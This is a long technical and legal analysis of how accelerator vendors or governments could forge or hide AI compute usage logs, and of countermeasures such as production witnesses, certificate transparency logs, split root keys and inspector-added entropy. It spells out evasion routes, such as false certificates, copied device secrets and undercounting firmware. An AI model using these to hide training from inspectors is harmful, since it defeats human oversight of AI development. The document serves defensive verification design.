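A vendor could help an owner hide a large training run by issuing many false certificates or by signing one firmware release. An owner needs about 317 chips working at full speed for a year to reach the EU's threshold. To hide all of that work with false certificates, the vendor would have to issue 317, one for each invented chip that the owner presents in place of a real one. An ordinary computer would sign log entries showing the invented chips as idle. With firmware that halves every count, the vendor would need to sign only once, and the owner could hide the same amount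 of work across 634 chips.

A vendor using false certificates or copied secrets to hide work needs the owner's help, because only the owner can give the inspector the false log. Firmware that undercounts work could hide it even if the owner honestly submitted every entry.

To frame an owner, the vendor has to make the verifier accept entries that the owner didn't send. If the verifier already has the hashes of the chip's genuine entries, a forged log won't match them. The vendor would also need the random numbers that the verifier sent to the chip. Those protections are missing if the verifier collects logs once a year and uses public random values, and they fail if the verifier is helping to frame the owner. An honest owner therefore has good reason to keep signed receipts for everything it sends.

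The vendor could instead invent a chip and accuse the owner of concealing it. One false certificate might be enough, because the accusation is only that an undeclared chip exists, whatever its workload. Even if a Caliptra certificate contained the hash of the owner's public key, that wouldn't prove the owner had used the chip, because anyone who controls the invented identity key can put the same hash in a certificate.

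Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the processors sign a certificate for each one's identifier. A chip invented by the vendor would have no such certificate. This helps an owner whom the verifier already trusts, but a suspected owner wouldn't have signed one for a chip it was hiding either, so a missing certificate wouldn't show whether the chip was invented or hidden.

Firmware that overcounts usage is the most dangerous way for the vendor to frame an owner. The chip would sign inflated totals with the right key, include the right random numbers and send them through the owner's normal connection. The hashes would match because the chip would have recorded only the false entries. The owner's defence would rest on job schedules and power bills, which an accuser could call incomplete.

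An intruder usually starts with less access than the vendor. An intruder who can use the provisioning HSM could issue false certificates but couldn't alter firmware. One with the firmware-signing key could alter firmware, but its measurement wouldn't match the reference file unless the intruder could also sign or replace that file. One with a list of device secrets could forge entries for the chips on the list. The vendor can do all of this and can make its records agree with each other.

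*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* warns that one malicious employee can compromise a component that ends up in many products. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the interviewee's view that a mask change involves many people, because copying a file of secrets may take only one person with the right access. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers and staff interviews useful largely because violations involve many people, so these methods are probably least useful for detecting a copied secret.

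A forged entry doesn't prove that the vendor was involved. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. An inspector who finds two valid versions of an entry knows that something has gone wrong with the key, but not who is responsible.

### 10,000 chips and 10,003 certificates

Suppose a vendor has shipped 10,000 accelerators of one model, and its provisioning CA's log lists 10,003 device certificates. An auditor checks the identifier in each certificate against the shipping records and finds three with no match. Two belong to chips that failed final test after certification, and the vendor shows the auditor the scrapped parts, but nobody can find a chip for the third.

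The third certificate may be a mistake, or somebody may have had a laptop's key certified. It could let one real chip run without logging, which would hide at most about 3.2 × 10²² operations a year, or 0.3 per cent of the EU threshold. The same error rate, three certificates in 10,000, would matter more across a whole product line. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. That many chips would mean 450 to 600 such certificates, more than the 317 needed to hide a threshold-sized run within a year.

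The auditor should match the whole list, because a sample is likely to miss so few false certificates. If all three were false and the auditor checked the chips for 500 randomly chosen certificates, the chance of finding at least one false certificate would be about 14 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would mean checking more than half of the chips.

Even a perfect match between chips and certificates would leave several frauds undiscovered:

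- Two chips with the same key need only one certificate. If the vendor leaves the second chip out of its shipping records, both totals stay at 10,000.
- A vendor with a copied secret can use the certificate that the genuine chip already has.
- The vendor could invent three shipments to match three false certificates. The auditor would need the buyers' records to notice, and a buyer might be part of the fraud.
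- A second certificate authority that the vendor hasn't disclosed could issue certificates that never appear in the log.

Firmware that miscounts and a rigged boot engine don't affect the count, so the count is good evidence only against false certificates, and only if the auditor can trust that the CA's log is complete.

The method also has to suit the vendor's certificates. Caliptra 2.x chips can have one certificate for each of two signature methods, so 10,000 chips could legitimately have 20,000 certificates. For AMD's server processors, the number of certificates is a very poor guide to the number of chips, because one chip can have a new certificate for every firmware version. These certificates all have the serial number zero, and their start dates depend on when somebody requested them.

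An outsider can't list AMD's certificates either. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page, notes that the service has no function for listing what it contains, so a caller must already know a processor's identifier. Guessing is hopeless because Turin's identifiers are random 8-byte numbers. Even if AMD had made 10 million of the processors, only about one guess in 1.8 trillion would find one. AMD would have to supply the list of chips.

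### What a discovered forgery would cost the vendor

Vendors have a commercial reason not to forge anything because, as CHIPS Alliance notes, returns and confidential computing depend on the same identity chain. In confidential computing, a customer such as a bank or an AI company checks the certificates of hardware it doesn't control before sending it secret data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, someone who forged a certificate couldn't necessarily read data in a secure environment that was already running, but could add a fake environment to a network, potentially without detection, and wait for somebody to use it.

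A vendor caught issuing one false certificate for a usage log would therefore give every confidential-computing customer a reason to doubt its chips. That risk is a serious deterrent and probably explains why a vendor would spend money on HSMs and audits that no regulator requires. It should reassure a verifier most about careless or routine forgery, which people would have many chances to discover.

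The argument is much weaker when discovery is unlikely. If exposure would cost a vendor $10 billion but the chance of exposure is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million, and a large customer or a government might offer something worth more. A vendor that copies a device's secret leaves no vendor signature that could reveal the forgery. The survey also considers a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency, and concludes that the attestation protocol would not prevent it from producing valid attestations. Such a vendor might expect protection if the forgery were discovered.

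How much the incentive helps also depends on who would be harmed. Vendors have the most to lose by framing an owner, because few companies would buy chips from a supplier that fabricates evidence against its customers. When a vendor helps an owner hide use, the owner benefits and both have reason to keep quiet. Other customers might decide that the fraud doesn't concern them. A dishonest employee doesn't bear most of the company's loss, so the incentive deters the employee only indirectly, by encouraging the vendor to guard its keys. The incentive hardly applies to a company that makes accelerators only for its own data centres, since it has no chip buyers to lose.

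## Judging whether a government could compel the vendor

A vendor with strong commercial reasons to stay honest might still forge evidence if its government ordered it to. The order could be secret, so the vendor's customers and foreign inspectors might not learn of it.

### The original argument, about websites

In *Certified Lies*, presented in 2010 and published in a shorter version in 2012, Soghoian and Stamm raised this problem for the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. In what they call a compelled certificate creation attack, a government uses a court order or other legal process to make an authority issue a false certificate. Its agents can then pose as a bank's website and read what visitors type, while the browser shows the usual padlock.

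The argument rests on several premises, and not all of them hold for accelerators.

| Premise about websites | Does it hold for accelerators? |
|---|---|
| Any of hundreds of authorities can certify any site | No, a chip's certificate has to lead to its own vendor's root |
| An authority has to obey its government | Yes, and the country with the factory may have power too |
| Issuing a false certificate is easy | Yes |
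| The victim can't recognise a false certificate | Only partly, because an inspector can check production records |
| The law covers this kind of help | Doubtful, because the laws concern surveillance |

When Soghoian and Stamm wrote, Microsoft trusted 264 root authorities, Apple 166 and Firefox 144. A government needed power over only one of them to impersonate any website. Far fewer governments could impersonate an H100, because NVIDIA's verification software accepts only NVIDIA's root. But a verifier who stops trusting NVIDIA has no other authority to rely on, whereas a browser maker can drop a bad authority and honest websites can get certificates from another.

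Issuing a false certificate takes little effort. A website authority only has to skip its identity check, and a provisioning CA would only have to skip checking that the key is in a chip. Soghoian and Stamm thought a government would more likely demand its own intermediate authority, which it could reuse indefinitely without the company's help or knowledge. The equivalent for accelerators is a certificate for a factory that doesn't exist, signed once by the vendor's root. A government could use it to certify any number of nonexistent chips.

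A false certificate is more likely to be discovered on a chip than on a website, because most web users never look at a site's certificate, while an inspector can keep every device certificate for years and compare it with shipping records. Soghoian and Stamm also argued that a government wouldn't want to use a certificate authority it runs itself, because anyone with a copy of the false certificate could trace it to that government. In 2013, Google found unauthorised certificates for its own domains and traced them to an authority under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, which blamed human error. If a government compels a company to issue the certificate instead, the certificate can be traced only to the company.

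Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had used the attack. They relied on surveillance products that seemed designed for it and on other cases in which governments compelled help, including one where a company had to switch on the microphone in a suspect's car. This appears to be the case in which a US appeals court ruled against the order in 2003, because the eavesdropping stopped the car's emergency service from working. A chip vendor could hardly use the same defence, since signing one more certificate doesn't interrupt anything.

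### What the laws reach

In the United States, the All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The Supreme Court relied on it in 1977 to uphold an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court weighed how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI needed its help. A vendor whose chip held evidence of a crime might have to help on the same grounds. But the Act only allows orders that support a case already before a court, and a government that wanted to deceive a treaty partner would have no obvious case to use.

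Soghoian and Stamm cite two other US statutes, one for criminal investigations and one for foreign intelligence. Both let a court require technical help from a very wide range of people, but only to carry out surveillance. An order for a false website certificate might fit these statutes because the certificate helps to intercept messages, which a false usage log does not do.

Confidential computing complicates this, because investigators could want a false device certificate to get a customer's secret data. If a court ordered one, nothing in it would prevent someone from also using it for usage logs.

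US law also allows secrecy orders, which forbid a company to reveal a demand it has received. These orders are well established, but it is unsettled whether a court could make a company lie, partly because the US Constitution limits compelled speech. An inspector should therefore ask a vendor to state regularly that it has received no order affecting its device keys. If the statements stop, the inspector is warned that the vendor may have received one, although a government might argue that stopping them breaks the secrecy order.

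In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice with a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice requires a telecommunications or postal operator to be able to help with surveillance, and can require the operator to remove encryption it has applied. The recipient may not reveal the notice without permission. A company that only designs chips, such as Graphcore in Bristol, could reasonably argue that it isn't a telecommunications operator, but a vendor that also runs cloud services would have a weaker argument.

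China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the broadest of these laws. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn. It makes no exception for signing keys. Huawei published a legal opinion in which the Chinese firm Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law doesn't oblige Huawei to put backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the statutes matter less than whether a company could refuse in practice. Soghoian and Stamm make a similar point about countries that aren't democracies. An inspector checking Huawei's Ascend chips would be prudent to assume that the company couldn't refuse.

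TSMC manufactures the H100 in Taiwan, so Taiwanese law matters too. The Communication Security and Surveillance Act requires telecommunications and postal companies to help with interception, but a fab or test house is neither. Emergency or mobilisation laws might give the government power over a factory, but it is unsettled how they would apply to an HSM on a production line.

| Law | Handing over data or helping with surveillance | Signing something false |
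|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Yes, within limits, to support an existing case | Unsettled |
| US surveillance statutes | Yes | Unsettled for surveillance, and no clear basis for a false usage log |
| UK technical capability notice | Yes, for telecommunications and postal operators | Not plainly, and a chip designer may not be covered |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Yes | Unsettled on its wording, but hard to refuse |
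| Taiwan's interception law | Yes, for telecommunications and postal companies | Not plainly, and a fab isn't covered |

None of these laws plainly says that a government may order a vendor to sign a false statement. But if the vendor has kept copies of its chips' device secrets, the government could obtain them with an order for data and forge log entries itself.

### The FBI's demand for signed firmware

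The closest precedent for compelled signing arose from the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers but didn't have its passcode. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act.

The FBI wanted special firmware that would let it try passcodes electronically, without long delays and without the phone erasing its data after ten wrong guesses. Because an iPhone runs only firmware that Apple has signed, the FBI couldn't use firmware it wrote itself. The order specified that the firmware should use the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone.

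Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had never given the government such a power and that forcing Apple to write code was compelled speech. The government replied that it could demand Apple's source code and signing key instead, if Apple preferred. In late March the government withdrew the case because someone outside Apple had found a way into the phone.

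No higher court ruled on the question. In a separate drug case, a magistrate judge in New York had refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped its appeal after somebody supplied the passcode.

An order for special accelerator firmware could look much like the FBI's order to Apple, down to the identifier of a single chip. But Apple's signature would have truthfully shown that Apple had approved the firmware, so the FBI wasn't asking Apple to deceive anyone. The accelerator vendor would also have to add the special firmware's measurement to its reference values before an inspector would accept it. The government would therefore need a second order, compelling the vendor to make a false public statement.

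The government's remark about Apple's signing key had a precedent in the Lavabit case. In 2013, a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider, to hand over the private key that protected its website, for an investigation of a single customer. Lavabit first supplied the key as a printout in tiny type. The court fined it $5,000 a day until it provided a usable copy, and the owner then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but only because Lavabit hadn't raised its main objections in time, so it remains unsettled whether a US court may demand a key that protects everybody in order to investigate one person.

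### The UK notice about encrypted backups

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the UK had issued a technical capability notice to Apple. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's cloud backups so that Apple can't read them. The government wanted access to these backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK that month and challenged the notice before a special tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the government had issued a second notice, limited to British users. As of that report, the dispute was unresolved, and Apple still wasn't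 offering the setting to new British users.

The UK notice was a demand for access to data, so it is weak evidence of whether the government could compel a false signature. It is better evidence about secrecy, since the public learned of the notice through a leak. A company with less money and a smaller public profile than Apple might have complied without anyone finding out. Apple could respond by withdrawing a feature, but an accelerator vendor can't withdraw the identity keys from chips it has already sold.

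### Cooperation without an order

None of these cases involved a government making a company certify a false device identity, and Soghoian and Stamm found no direct evidence that a government had forced a certificate authority to issue even a false website certificate. Secrecy rules could hide such orders, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

Governments also have other ways to get a company's help. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The agencies rigged machines that the company sold to governments around the world. As owners, they needed no court order, and most employees didn't know.

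Ordinary business dealings also give a government influence. NVIDIA has needed US permission to sell its more advanced chips in China, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. An auditor who looked only at statutes would miss this kind of pressure, though neither fact suggests that the companies would forge anything.

### China's questions about the H20

A dispute about NVIDIA's H20 chip shows how hard it is for a vendor to answer such suspicions. NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to sell in China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and provide documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown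 technology as mature.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding them would help hackers.

The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips while its own chip industry was growing. The accusation is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. But outsiders can't verify NVIDIA's denial, because they can't read the chip's security firmware. They would have the same reason to doubt a usage log signed by an H20, even if NVIDIA were telling the truth.

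### US proposals for exported chips

The proposals that China's regulator had in mind have since come much closer to becoming law. Ansari notes that existing export controls assume officials can tell whether a chip has been diverted after sale, but don't provide a way to do so. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to provide one. An early text published by the House Select Committee on China would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in covered chips before export.

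According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The office estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money.

A softer text followed in June, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed giving the department a year to issue a final rule. The rule could rely on any of several methods:

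- inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company that its chips are all accounted for
- firmware or software that estimates a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server
- another method that the department considers reliable

The June text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or any function that would seriously weaken a chip's security. It also doesn't call for hardware changes to verify location. Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, would be exempt, as would chips inside the United States.

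A foreign government might be only slightly reassured by those exclusions. They mean only that this law doesn't direct such measures, and they leave the department's other enforcement powers intact. Huizenga would also let the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. Chips of the same model could then lawfully run different firmware in different countries, so an inspector couldn't treat an unusual measurement as suspicious in itself.

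In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final version with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the final bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which sounds closer to the flexible June text than to the early one.

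NVIDIA has also moved towards chip tracking, which an industry group that includes the company had earlier called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

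Fleet Intelligence is a program on the owner's servers, not a hidden function in the chip. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), its code is open source, and it sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also use attestation to check that the hardware is genuine. Owners can then show US export officials which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will inspect some sites in person. NVIDIA hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses.

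This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's denial about the H20, since the software only reads data and the owner installs it. Neither the bill nor the software requires NVIDIA to sign anything false. False device identities would defeat their purpose, since anyone who extracts a chip's private key could fake its location, as Scher and Thiergart warn. A foreign government will still notice that NVIDIA's customers abroad now have to run software that reports to an American company for the benefit of American officials.

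### Why a treaty is harder than domestic regulation

Whether the power to compel a vendor matters depends on who is checking whom.

| Inspection | Government with most power over the vendor | Forgery to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| US regulator checks a US data centre with NVIDIA chips | The regulator's own | Invented use, which the owner could contest in court |
| Chinese inspector checks a US data centre with NVIDIA chips | The owner's | Hidden use |
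| US inspector checks a Chinese data centre with NVIDIA chips | The inspector's | Invented use |
| US inspector checks a Chinese data centre with Huawei chips | The owner's | Hidden use |

A domestic regulator has little reason to worry that its own government will compel the vendor. If the US government made NVIDIA hide a company's training run, it would mainly be deceiving itself. The regulator can also order the vendor to open its records and punish it for lying.

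Under a treaty, the government that can give orders to the vendor may be the one that wants to cheat. An independent owner might refuse to help it cheat, but Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be closely involved in major AI projects. The government, the owner and the vendor could then work together to deceive the foreign inspector.

If the United States and China both used NVIDIA chips, the US government could try to hide work in American data centres and fabricate violations in Chinese ones, while China could do neither without stealing keys or defeating the chips' protections. China might reasonably refuse such a treaty even if it thought forgery unlikely, because it couldn't prove a forgery afterwards. It could also dismiss a real violation as an American fabrication, and the United States would struggle to prove otherwise.

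If each country uses its own vendor's chips, the arrangement looks fairer but the logs become less useful, because each government would have power over the company that vouches for its data centres and could hide its own use. Buying from a vendor in a third country would help only if both sides trusted that country's government to resist pressure from the other side. The parties could instead split custody of the signing keys, so that no government could order a false certificate on its own.

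## Limiting how far the vendor must be trusted

Splitting the signing keys is one of several measures that could stop a vendor, or a government with power over it, from forging a log on its own. These measures apply at different points in a chip's life, and each leaves the vendor some way to cheat.

| Stage | Measure | Vendor power it limits | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip generates its secret in front of witnesses | Keeping a copy of an injected secret | Rig the generator, or read the fuses later |
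| Certification | Public logs of certificates and firmware | Issuing secret certificates or special reference files | Copy a secret, or publish a false certificate |
| Certification | Root key split between countries | Creating a new authority | Misuse a factory authority it already runs |
| Delivery | An inspector enrols each chip | Inventing chips | Use a copied secret |
| Delivery | The inspector adds random bits to the chip | Using a secret copied at the factory | Read the new bits during a repair |
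| Operation | The inspector also signs the firmware | Installing firmware that miscounts | Hide a flaw that reviewers miss |
| Operation | A second recorder from another maker | Falsifying totals by a large amount | Falsify them within the recorder's margin of error |

### Witnesses on the production line

Outside witnesses can do most where each chip generates its own device secret, because they don't have to vouch for an HSM.

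Apple already brings in an outsider when it certifies servers. *Private Cloud Compute* describes Apple's service of the same name, which uses servers with Apple chips to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. At the factory, staff take high-resolution images of each server's components, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against data from independent sources, while an observer who isn't affiliated with Apple monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's chip. A user's phone won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

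According to Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), Apple keeps the certificate authority offline, and no one person can complete the certification process. A software toolkit runs five checks on every server, and a single session may cover thousands of servers. The toolkit can also print the queries behind any check so that a person can repeat them by hand, which would be useful to an inspector.

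Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple commissions these audits and publishes a new report every quarter. An inspector would still need its own auditor, because Apple chose this one and, under the report's terms, outside readers should not rely on it. Ernst & Young also didn't test physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers.

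Apple's observer watches servers arrive, which is too late to show whether anybody copied a chip's secret during manufacture. For accelerators, witnesses would have to be at final test, when the chip creates the secret. On a Caliptra production line, they could do the following:

1. Take sample chips and compare their start-up code with the published version.
2. Record everything that passes between the tester and each chip.
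3. Copy each public key as it leaves the chip in a signing request.
4. Count the chips that pass, and watch staff destroy the ones that fail.
5. Compare their list of public keys with the certificates that the vendor issues.

The fifth step makes it much harder for the vendor to certify a key held on a laptop, because the witnesses would have no record of its public key coming from a chip. The list takes little storage, about 194 MB for two million ECDSA public keys. Staffing costs more, since a production line that runs day and night needs at least three shifts of witnesses. The vendor also has to let outsiders watch a confidential process.

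Witnesses can't see inside the silicon, so they wouldn't notice a rigged random number generator. A rigged chip could hide the secret in output that is supposed to look random, and even a complete recording wouldn't reveal it. The witnesses also won't be present when a chip comes back for repair.

### Public logs of certificates and firmware

Google proposed Certificate Transparency to expose false website certificates that authorities issue in secret. As *RA-WEBs* (2024) explains, browsers such as Chrome trust an authority only if it discloses every certificate it issues. A public log gives each certificate a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish it within a set period called the maximum merge delay. Anyone can download the log and look for certificates that shouldn't exist.

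The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't remove or change one without being detected. The operator hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To prove that a certificate is in a log of 2 million, the operator needs to supply only 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything that was in yesterday's.

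An accelerator vendor could submit every device certificate to such a log, and inspectors could reject usage entries from any chip whose certificate isn't in it. The vendor could still certify a key that doesn't belong to any chip, but the certificate would be public, and an auditor comparing the number of chips with the number of certificates might find it. The check would also exclude certificates issued in secret by an undisclosed authority. The log's timestamps would help after a factory break-in, because inspectors could keep accepting certificates published before the break-in.

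A dishonest operator might show different versions of the log to different inspectors. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which proposes a log for hardware benchmarks, calls this a split-view attack and notes that the final hash alone doesn't prevent it. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses sign each new final hash, and to reject any hash with too few signatures. Under a treaty, each government could act as a witness.

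Certificate Transparency works for websites partly because site owners check the logs for false certificates in their names. An accelerator's owner could likewise check for a second certificate under the chip's identifier. But a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to notice it, so somebody has to compare the log with production and shipping records.

Vendors may object that a public log would reveal their production figures to competitors. *Atlas* (2026), a proposal for certifying connected devices, raises this concern and suggests that vendors could use random identifiers or issue surplus certificates as decoys. Random identifiers would do little harm here if the vendor gave auditors a list matching them to chips. Decoys would make the count unreliable, because an auditor couldn't tell a decoy from a fraudulent certificate. *Atlas* also acknowledges that a vendor could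 keep copies of its devices' private keys, and a certificate log wouldn't reveal this.

The same kind of log can hold measurements of approved firmware. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on its Private Cloud Compute servers in an append-only log, and phones send data only to servers whose measurements appear in it. If an accelerator vendor did the same with its reference values, it could no longer give one inspector a special file that listed altered firmware as approved.

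The log would show which firmware the vendor had approved, but someone would still have to read the firmware to find out whether it counts correctly. Apple promises to release each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the related update becomes available, if that is sooner. Ninety days is far too long for usage logs, because 100,000 accelerators running at full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors should therefore see the code before any chip runs it. They should also ask for source code, so that they can compile it themselves and check that its measurement matches the published one. Apple releases the compiled programs but only part of the source.

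### Splitting the root key between countries

A public log exposes a false authority after the vendor has created it. Splitting the root key could prevent the vendor from creating one alone.

The classic method is Shamir's secret sharing, in which *n* people each hold a share of a key and any *k* of them can rebuild it. With *k* = 2, the dealer hides the key *s* in a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*

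Here *a* is a random number, and person *i* receives *f*(*i*). One point on the line reveals nothing about *s*, because for every possible *s* there is a line through that point. Two people can compute *s* from their points, for example as *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, and use polynomials with more terms when *k* is higher.

Richardson discusses how to choose these numbers for companies, which mostly fear losing their keys. He suggests placing at least *k* shareholders on each of two continents, so that either group can still use the key if travel stops. Under a treaty, this would defeat the purpose of splitting the key, since one government might be able to coerce a whole group. Richardson also advises keeping *k* secret so that attackers don't know how many people to coerce. Treaty partners would need to know *k* to tell whether the split protected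 them.

Suppose the United States and China each hold two shares, a neutral country holds one, and signing requires four. Neither rival can sign without the other, even with the neutral country's help, and the group can still sign if one share is unavailable.

With secret sharing, whoever rebuilds the key to use it could copy it. Threshold signing avoids this by having each party use its share to calculate part of a signature. The parts combine into one valid signature without anyone rebuilding the key. A simpler arrangement is to give each party its own root key and have inspectors require certificates from several roots. This works with any signature method, including ML-DSA, but the certificate chains take up more space.

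The parties have to create the new key together. If the vendor splits a root key that it already has, nobody can prove that it didn't keep the original.

A split root also doesn't stop the vendor from misusing a factory authority that the root has already approved. To prevent that, the parties would have to sign the device certificates as well, which they could do in batches, as Apple does for its servers. At 5,000 chips a session, 2 million chips a year would take 400 sessions, a full-time job for each country's staff.

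The larger drawback is that any party with a veto can halt signing. A government that refused to sign could hold up deliveries of new chips. Richardson warns that if nobody can sign a fresh revocation list, every identity becomes invalid once the last list expires. A country leaving the treaty could thus disable the checks on the whole fleet, so the parties should put revocation under a separate key that needs fewer signers. Accidents can also block signing. The key that secures the internet's naming system is kept in a vault, and when the vault once failed to open, its keepers had to have it drilled.

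### Enrolling chips in person

When chips are delivered, an inspector can record each one's public key and afterwards accept only log entries signed with those keys. The vendor could still issue certificates for invented chips, but the inspector would ignore them.

The inspector can go further and sign its own certificate for each key, which creates a second certificate chain beside the vendor's. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes how to store such a chain on a Caliptra chip. (SPDM is a standard protocol for requesting certificates and measurements from a device.) The chip has numbered slots for certificate chains. The vendor's chain is in slot 0, which nobody can change. Slot 2 is for the owner and slot 3 for a tenant, meaning a customer who rents the machine, while slot 1 is unused. The steps would be:

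1. The inspector checks the chip using the vendor's chain.
2. The inspector asks for a signing request for the owner-renewable key and sends a random number.
3. The chip returns the request inside a message that contains the random number, signed with the runtime firmware's key.
4. The inspector checks the message and signs a certificate.
5. Someone with permission to write to the slot installs the new chain.
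6. The inspector reads the chain back and uses it from then on.

CHIPS Alliance also lets the chip request certificates for two firmware-bound keys, but the inspector would have to visit again after firmware updates.

The first three steps depend on the vendor's chain, so a remote computer with a copy of the device secret could pass them. The inspector therefore needs to connect directly to the chip by cable, with all the chip's other connections unplugged, as an owner does when enrolling a new chip. At five minutes a chip, enrolling 100,000 chips would take about 8,300 hours, or between four and five years of one person's work. Enrolling them in a warehouse before delivery would probably be quicker than visiting data centres.

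The inspector has no slot of its own and would have to borrow one. Whoever controls the slot's credential could delete the inspector's chain but couldn't forge a replacement, because that would require the inspector's private key.

Only some NVIDIA products accept a second certificate chain. On the ConnectX-9 network card, NVIDIA keeps its own chain in slot 0 and lets customers install theirs in other slots. It doesn't allow this on its external root-of-trust chips, which are security chips separate from the component they protect. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, these chips' certificates all lead to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA doesn't support any alternative.

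An inspector shouldn't reject a product only because it has no free certificate slot. Certificates are public, so the inspector can keep the chip's certificate on its own server, and the chip signs with the same key in either case. A slot is mainly a convenience for outsiders who want to verify the chip without contacting the inspector. Wherever the certificate chain is stored, enrolment doesn't protect against a copied secret.

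### Random bits from the inspector

Field entropy, the random bits an owner burns into a chip after delivery, lets an honest owner stop the vendor from forging entries with a secret copied at the factory.

The added bits give an inspector no protection when the owner and vendor work together. The vendor has the device secret, and the owner has the chip containing the added bits. If the owner recorded the bits, or sends the chip to the vendor to have its fuses read, the two can calculate every key the chip uses and sign a false log on any computer.

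The inspector would need to add bits of its own, so that the log-signing key depends on all three parties:

log secret = KDF(device secret, owner's bits, inspector's bits)

No two of them could then calculate the key from what they hold. The owner's bits matter as much as the inspector's, because without them the vendor and the inspector could together frame the owner.

No published accelerator design supports this fully. Caliptra comes closest, because it mixes all the field entropy into the owner-renewable key, and there is enough space for the owner and the inspector to add 128 bits each. An inspector would also need the following:

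- **A private way to deliver the bits.** The inspector can't encrypt them with a key that the chip derives from its device secret, because a vendor with a copy could decrypt them. They have to go in over a direct cable, or the chip has to generate them while the inspector watches.
- **Fuses that nobody can read afterwards.** A chip would have to erase the inspector's bits before it opened for repair, and the inspector would enrol it again when it came back.
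- **Control over the slot.** The owner mustn't be able to fill the inspector's fuses first. If the owner later burned more bits, the key would change, and the inspector would have to treat the chip as new.
- **Seals or surveillance.** An owner with a good laboratory might be able to read the fuses under a microscope.

The vendor also designed the circuit that mixes the bits. A rigged chip could accept the inspector's bits and never use them, so the inspector should at least confirm that the chip's public key changed. That test isn't conclusive, because a rigged chip could change the key in a way the vendor can predict.

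### A second signature on the firmware

Even with all these measures, the vendor could still release firmware that undercounts use. Caliptra's firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, so an owner can refuse an update that it suspects would overstate its use.

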